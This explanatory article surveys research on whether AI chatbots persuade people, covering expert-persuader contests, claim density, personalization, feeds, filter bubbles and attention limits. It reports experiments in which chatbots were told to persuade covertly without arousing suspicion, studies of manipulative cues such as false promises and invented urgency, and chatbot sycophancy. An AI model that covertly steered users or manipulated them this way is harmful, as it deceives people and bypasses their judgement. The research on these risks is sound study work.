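# AI persuasion and curated feeds: whether language models can change people's beliefs, and whether filter bubbles make the risk worse

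## Persuasion, feed ranking and trust: the terms and how they are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers have studied it mostly in chatbots, which can argue with a person on almost any subject. Hundreds of millions of people now use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some discuss politics with them (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). An older line of research covers the ranking systems of social media and news apps, which select the posts and stories each person sees, and therefore the arguments they encounter.

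A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. Its operator can give it a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions supplied before the user types anything and normally hidden from the user. The system prompt can set a tone, rule out topics or tell the model which side of an issue to argue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave each model a stance on a British political issue and one of eight ways to argue for it, such as telling stories or supplying facts. The simplest version told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

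Prompts like these produce overt persuasion, in which the chatbot argues openly for a position on an assigned topic. In stealth persuasion, the chatbot includes its arguments in conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested stealth persuasion in a field experiment. The chatbot was instructed to argue against each user's position on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion, for instance when the user asked about the economy.

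### What persuasion changes, and by what means

A belief is something a person holds to be true, for example that a vaccine is safe. An attitude is an evaluation, such as approval of a vaccination campaign. Behaviour is what the person does, such as turning up for the injection. The evidence suggests that a change in one is not a reliable sign of change in the others. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots urge UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points and also improved attitudes to the petitions. But across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and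 1 a perfect one. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing these by deceiving the person or bypassing their judgement. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat persuasion as the umbrella term and divide it into "rational persuasion" and manipulation, but note that other writers use the word only for the rational kind. They also concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

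Either process can happen without anyone planning the result. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, a definition that deliberately omits intent. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, an outcome Google had never intended.

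The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a change on a rating scale does not show what caused it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often a Google model used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency, separately from how far people's views and choices moved. The model was not reliably more successful when it used more cues. On public policy, a model told to use the cues did no better than one given the same hidden goal without that instruction.

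Misinformation, in the strict sense, is false information, but a set of true statements can also mislead. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, calls a message misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate figures showing that US poverty fell under Donald Trump and rose under Joe Biden. The post left out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that came and went with it. This is usually called cherry-picking, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines as presenting only the facts that suit a narrative while omitting readily available ones that contradict it.

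True but one-sided posts may well be a larger problem than false ones. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) summarizes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. Unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about the vaccines had a total effect 46 times as large. One of the most viewed was a true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination. The factor of 46 is rough because it is based on survey responses and modelling rather than vaccination records, but the unflagged posts would still have had the larger effect even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

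### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion follow the same plan. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' version, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation about a non-political topic. Afterwards, all participants rated the statement again. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes.

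Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and even traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from either the conversation or chance. The control conversation accounts for the drift in answers when people are asked the same question twice. If the persuasion group's average rises from 50 to 62 and the control group's rises from 50 to 52, the estimated effect is the 12-point rise minus the 2-point rise, or 10 points.

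The choice of control also determines what an experiment can show. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read cards that argued for one side, so their results measure what a conversation with the model adds to reading one-sided material. This is a harder test than comparing the conversation with small talk.

An average shift of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Take ten people, and count anyone above 50 as a supporter:

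| Ratings before | Ratings after | Average shift | People who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 30, five at 70 | Five at 40, five at 80 | 10 points | 0 of 10 |
| Five at 30, five at 70 | Three at 30, five at 70, two at 80 | 10 points | 2 of 10 |
| Ten at 45 | Ten at 55 | 10 points | 10 of 10 |

The same average shift can occur whether nobody or everybody changes sides, so some researchers also count the people who switch. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a "flip", in which someone crosses 50 in the direction the model argued for, from a "strengthening", such as a move from 60 to 90. They report both as odds ratios. The odds of a flip are the number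 of people who flipped divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high after the conversation as after the cards.

The meaning of "percentage point" depends on the outcome being measured. For attitudes, it means one point on the 0–100 agreement scale. For petition signing, it means one person in a hundred. In an experiment where participants could give away a £1 bonus, it meant one extra penny per person. A percentage point also differs from a percentage of an effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models instructed to supply facts moved people by 10.60 points, while models with the bare instruction moved them by 8.34. The first group was 27% more persuasive, a difference of a little over two points.

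Researchers usually also give a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. When the same team gave the models personal details about the user, or trained them on such details, persuasion rose by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real ("statistically significant"), though small.

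Some studies use seven-point scales instead, and others record money or clicks. To compare their results, researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If half of a group answers 30 and half answers 70, the average is 50 and everyone is 20 away from it, so the standard deviation is 20. A shift of 5 points in that group is 0.25 SD. On a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.6, a shift of 0.4 is also 0.25 SD, so the two effects are the same size relative to the spread of answers. However, the same 5-point shift would count as 0.5 SD in a group whose answers spread only half as widely.

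In the experiment on universal basic income, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), and a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. If one SD were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the first effect would be under one point and the second would be 9 points.

All these figures describe people who took part in the conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader must first get people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into a "receive" step and an "accept" step. Reach is the share of people who receive the message. If a conversation shifts its participants by 10 points but only one in fifty targeted voters takes part, the average shift among all targeted voters is 0.2 points.

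### Feeds, bubbles and trust

A feed is the scrolling list of posts or stories in an app. Feed ranking automatically selects and orders those items for each user, usually by how likely the user is to click, comment or keep watching. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

A filter bubble forms when a system's personalization narrows what a person sees. People create echo chambers themselves, by choosing like-minded company and sources. The two can look identical from the outside, but switching off personalization would end only the filter bubble. Chatbots can also narrow what a person sees through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

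Calibrated trust means believing an AI's answers about as often as they are right, and doubting the ones likely to be wrong. If a chatbot is right eight times in ten, someone who accepts every answer trusts it too much. Someone who accepts eight answers in ten at random has the right overall level of trust but is not telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Where the worry came from

Concern about feeds came first. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser described how Facebook had dropped his conservative friends from his feed because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He warned that personalization would give each user a private world of information, and that users would not know what it left out.

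The Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018 turned attention from selection to targeting. Newspapers reported that the firm, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had used a personality quiz to obtain the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not consented. The firm had advertised that it could target voters by personality. Nobody has established how many votes this changed, if any. In the chatbot experiments, personal details added 0.43 points, which gives little support to the larger claims for such targeting.

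Conversation became the focus in 2023. Burtell and Woodside imagined a companion chatbot that asks its user about a televised debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. In October of that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) starts from this forecast and asks why so little AI persuasion has shown up in elections.

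Four views now divide the field, though a person can consistently hold more than one of them:

- Chatbots already persuade better than people do, trained debaters and canvassers included, largely because of their claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims they make in a conversation.
- Limited attention keeps this skill from mattering much, because few people will sit through a long political conversation with a chatbot unless someone pays them to.
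- Feed ranking matters more than any single message, because it governs what people see day after day.
- Conversation with AI leaves people better informed on the whole, because it gives them evidence that bears on what they already believe and corrects some of their errors.

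## The view that chatbots now persuade better than people

Until 2025, experiments comparing language models with human persuaders found them about equally persuasive on average. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched five databases for studies that compared the two directly. They found seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. On average, the language models were 0.02 SD more persuasive (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is not a detectable difference.

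That average mostly reflects older technology. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2022, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. The results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so there could be settings where one side was much more persuasive that the average doesn't show. When the researchers analysed model, topic and format together, the language models did about half an SD better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. That estimate is shaky because it comes from fitting five coefficients to 12 data points.

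Conversation also increased persuasion in a much larger experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points towards its position, and those who talked with the model instead moved 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the gain may depend on the model or on how researchers set up the conversation.

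### Voters in three countries

Voters usually know a good deal about the main candidates in a national election, which makes their preferences hard to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested in three countries whether chatbots could change them. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Each person then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and answered the question again. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

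The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, says the first effect was roughly four times that of traditional adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, calls the American result "not a huge effect" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, but says it is substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

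The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the team ran similar experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections. The Canadian chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish ones for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. When the chatbots could argue without restrictions, people who had talked to opposing chatbots ended up 10.0 points apart in Canada and 9.9 points apart in Poland. The same gap in the United States was 2.9 points. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so the average shift from a single chatbot is smaller. Waldron reports a shift of about 10 points among voters who started out against the chatbot's candidate, and those voters had the most room to shift toward that candidate.

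The American effect was probably smaller partly because few politicians are as familiar to voters as Trump. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among the 193 participants without a strong view, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued for no. People with strong views moved less. Compared with similar people in a control group, strong opponents shifted 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters shifted 5.6 points away from it.

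Voting intentions also changed. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after talking to his chatbot than after talking to Poilievre's. The equivalent difference for Harris was 3.1 points. In the United States, supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot also said they were slightly more likely to vote, by between two and three points on a 100-point scale. Participants gave all these answers minutes after a conversation, and the researchers did not observe anyone's actual vote.

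The comparison with adverts was indirect, because it used results from other experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested an advert and chatbots in the same experiment, which had 12,988 American participants in all. The question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The researchers had planned the same test for the minimum wage, but their video displayed as a blank page, so they used an advert from their 2025 study instead. They estimated that it would have moved 5.9% of this sample, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots.

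That 2025 study, which used older models in a similar setting, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer result suggests progress. But the newer result compares two campaign methods that take very different amounts of a voter's time. A typical conversation had seven exchanges, and the chatbot wrote about 600 words. To learn whether a person would have been less persuasive in the same chat, researchers had to have people take the chatbot's role.

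### Contests with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with progressively stronger human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. The conversations were live, by text, and covered ten British policy questions. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

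The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary survey workers. To find skilled persuaders, the researchers held a tournament in which 1,154 people competed over four rounds and nearly 9,500 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. Everyone except the survey workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

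| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a second round, for which 43 of the debaters returned. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their old conversations alongside how much each had changed the other person's view. At any point they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement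 may be due to chance. The AI's lead over debaters, calculated within each round, fell from 6.0 points in the first round to 4.1 in the second.

Averages could hide a few people who were as persuasive as the AI, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which makes an outstanding individual harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

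The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its advantage was 7.0 points among participants who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The effects of both the AI and the human persuaders shrank considerably over the following months.

Some of the rules favoured the AI. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human side, but it also stopped people from using prepared paragraphs, as a campaign volunteer might. The conversations were also between strangers, whereas friends and doctors persuade people who already trust them. In a courtroom or a negotiation, the persuader's physical presence may also matter. Experienced salespeople and politicians did not take part. The result is strong evidence about typed conversation between strangers, which political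 campaigns already use on a large scale, but it does not show what would happen face to face.

### Model size, training and personal data

If chatbots beat champion debaters, where that skill comes from affects who will have it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations on 707 British political issues, and varied the possible sources of the skill separately.

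Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. The team gave openly available models the same conversational training to keep the comparison fair, and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Among commercial models, which each company fine-tunes in its own way, size had no reliable effect. GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

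Chen, Kalla and Le also found consistent differences between companies. In their second experiment, with 6,157 people and the models of late 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok last when the researchers averaged the results for each policy. Persuasiveness does not simply follow general ability, since Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult academic test at its release.

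Training a model specifically to persuade can make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two methods on open models from Meta's Llama family. The first trained a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The second used a reward model, a separate program trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply will persuade the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. The team reports that the smallest Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

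A model of that size needs little computing power, so groups with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the large companies' safeguards. The same selection method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies resemble one another and leave less to choose from. The companies behind the best systems could still gain influence because, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, they can decide which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access.

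Instructions mattered about as much as this special training. Of the eight prompts, the one to supply facts did best, adding a little over two points, and the runner-up added 1.4. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (a door-to-door campaigning technique that relies on long, non-judgemental conversation) have a good reputation among campaigners, but both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

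Personal data contributed least, whether the researchers put it in the chatbot's instructions, trained models on it or gave it to the reward model that helped choose replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point to an effect of about 8.5 points. In Poland, Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot without personalization and found that the gap between the groups assigned to the two candidates fell by 1.6 points. The margin of error ran from a 6.0-point fall to a 2.9-point rise, so the result does not rule out a sizeable benefit from personalization. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages written for a specific type of reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

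Earlier research on microtargeting, the practice of fitting a message to each recipient's traits, had looked more promising. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used the matching messages. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, and they naturally rate arguments from their own side highly. Personalization can help only to the extent that different arguments work on different people, and the small gains suggest that people respond in fairly similar ways. A chatbot also reads every objection its user types, so a profile of the user may add little.

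Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would produce an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Chatbots in these conditions made 22.5 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 across the whole study.

### Claim density

The leading explanation of AI's advantage is that it makes more claims. According to this claim-density account, people change their minds more when a persuader gives them more checkable statements, and a machine that writes hundreds of words a second can supply more of them than anyone typing.

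When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, those that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among commercial models.

A correlation of this kind could have another cause. In the peer review file for Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that observing which tactics a chatbot used could not establish which ones worked. The version under review covered only the United States. The Canadian and Polish experiments in the published version tested one tactic directly, by forbidding some chatbots to use facts and evidence. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points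 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

Chen, Kalla and Le caution that banning a chatbot from using facts may make it worse in general, since arguing without facts is awkward. The objection is fair, but awkwardness alone probably doesn't explain the loss of more than half the effect in both countries.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested a slower AI that wrote shorter replies. In their first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The modified AI wrote about 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

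Participants especially noticed the loss of information. They rated the slower AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only six or seven points. They also found the slower version more humanlike.

The pattern held for human persuaders too. Across 13 groups of conversations, with both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average opinion shift, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Most human persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

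Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. If every claim added 0.3 points, going from 12 claims to 37 would have added 7.5 points, but the actual gain was 4.2. The 2026 results fit better if each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount.

Even so, the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters is a problem for this explanation. Coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and had longer conversations, but was no more persuasive. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims across all conversations, people were 1.4 points ahead of the AI, just within the margin of error. The AI wins by making many more claims, but skilled people may get more out of each one, through their choice of argument or some quality that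 a count misses.

The slowed AI also differed from the normal one in three ways at once, since it wrote less, took longer and made fewer claims. Long, fast replies may persuade partly because they leave people less time to think of objections. Even if the claims themselves persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. That would be closer to bypassing people's judgement than to giving them reasons, and the experiments so far cannot distinguish it from the other possibilities.

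Chen, Kalla and Le found the most direct conflicting evidence. They tested the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which tells the model to supply information, against a plain instruction to persuade. The information instruction made no overall difference. It appeared to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, though most of these gains were within the margin of error, and it made OpenAI's models clearly less persuasive. GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by 17.1 percentage points with the plain instruction and 12.7 with the information instruction. For GPT-5 the figures were 20.4 and 11.0.

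To find out why, the researchers had another language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's views changed. Suggesting a concrete step, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. But a chatbot may suggest such steps mainly to people who are already changing their minds, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

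The two sets of results may be compatible. Chen, Kalla and Le rated the prominence of evidence on a five-point scale rather than counting claims. Newer models may also make plenty of claims without being told to, so asking for more only makes them sound like a reference book. In the earlier study, the instruction raised GPT-4o's output from fewer than 10 claims to more than 25. Still, the conflict weakens any general rule that more evidence means more persuasion. It also suggests that the contests with debaters, where every AI used the information prompt, may have understated how persuasive OpenAI's models could be.

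### From opinions to actions

Claim density explains people's opinions better than their actions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, changes in attitudes and in signatures were barely correlated, and information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action. Giving people concrete facts about what their own contribution would achieve was one approach that worked.

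Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used that approach in a contest over charitable giving. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain how individual donations lead to measurable results. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

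The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, with the widest gap on helping them plan how to act, and they found it more empathetic. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of being convinced, since people who have just given money have reason to think well of whoever asked.

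The donations were real, which makes this stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale. But the most anyone could give was £1 they had just received, a much smaller commitment than the regular payments charities depend on. The canvassers also had to persuade strangers by typing, without the voice and physical presence they would normally have on a doorstep.

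## The view that attention limits persuasion more than skill does

The people in these experiments had agreed, usually for pay, to sit through a conversation with a stranger, but campaigns cannot count on voters to do the same. Sceptics of AI persuasion argue that getting voters' attention is harder than persuading them, and that skill in argument does little to help get it. Their case starts from older research on why political messages so often fail.

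### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller set out the "receive" and "accept" steps of persuasion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). For Zaller, receiving a message means both coming across it and understanding it.

People who follow politics closely receive far more political messages than people who don't. They are also better at rejecting unwelcome ones, because they know enough to notice when an argument conflicts with their values or comes from the other side. People who ignore politics may be easy to persuade, but they seldom hear political arguments.

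The people whose views change most can therefore be those who are moderately informed. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of American liberals between 1964 and 1966, when the case for the Vietnam War was much louder than the case against it. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it in response to an antiwar message that was only beginning to spread.

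The evidence supports the first step of Zaller's model better than the second. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both steps on the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over free trade with the United States. Of the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the US, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no more likely than the rest to form an opinion that matched their existing loyalties. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a heated campaign, anyone who receives the message can connect it to their own values. If so, inattentive voters would be harder to persuade than the model implies, even by a campaign that reached them.

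### Adverts and canvassing before AI

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 adverts from the US presidential campaign, run with 34,000 people between March and November 2016. Each participant watched one or two campaign adverts, or a car insurance advert as a control. On average, a campaign advert moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

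The researchers found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on particular people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones.

Field experiments on real campaigns point the same way. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier experiments on mail, phone calls, adverts and canvassing, and added nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. The nine new experiments, in which canvassers from the group Working America talked to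 voters on their doorsteps, found an average effect of zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on the vote in a field test of adverts with more than 1.1 million views.

Two exceptions help explain this pattern. Contact more than two months before a general election appeared to move people by about two points when measured immediately, but the effect had gone in the studies that checked again later. In ballot measure campaigns, the average effect was 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman argue that a general election gives voters a party label to rely on, which a ballot measure lacks, and that by the final weeks voters have already taken in whatever information they care to keep.

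Lin and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, since their chatbots moved people more on the Massachusetts ballot measure than in the presidential race. The timing of the presidential experiment was also similar to that of the cases in which Kalla and Broockman saw effects that later disappeared.

Campaigns can sometimes do better with careful preparation. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. In one state, according to a 2017 summary by Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than conventional targeting would have. But this approach didn't work everywhere, and few campaigns can afford it.

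These results do not show that attention is the main obstacle. Participants in the advert experiments watched the adverts, and the canvassers spoke to voters face to face, but few votes changed in either case. This supports the broader claim that people who have already chosen a side are hard to persuade, whoever is talking to them. The chatbot experiments are evidence against that claim, at least for policy questions and in the short term. They do not test whether attention is the main obstacle, because the researchers supplied the audience.

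### Supply, demand and misinformation

The narrower claim became prominent in a debate about AI-written misinformation. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that people would not consume much more misinformation even if language models flooded the internet with it, as many commentators then expected. Extra supply matters only if misinformation is scarce or people want more than they can find. Misinformation is already plentiful and free, and most of it goes unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, seeks it out. Conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, although they are about equally available everywhere, which suggests that demand explains the difference.

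They answered the worry about quality in a similar way, arguing that people who get their news from a few mainstream outlets would not see better-written falsehoods, and that AI could also help those outlets improve. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained ground overall. The expensive part of using personalized falsehoods is getting them in front of people, which AI does not make cheaper. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* similarly argues that AI saves bad actors money without giving them new capabilities.

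This argument is persuasive for false posts that have to compete for notice. It is weaker for true but one-sided material, which reached a far larger audience than outright falsehoods in the study of vaccine posts on Facebook. It also rests mostly on evidence from rich democracies, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Competition for attention matters less in that case, because a person who asks a chatbot a question has already decided to pay attention.

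Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, returned to the subject after the newer persuasion experiments in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that chatbots can outperform experienced fundraisers, which he would have doubted five years earlier. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

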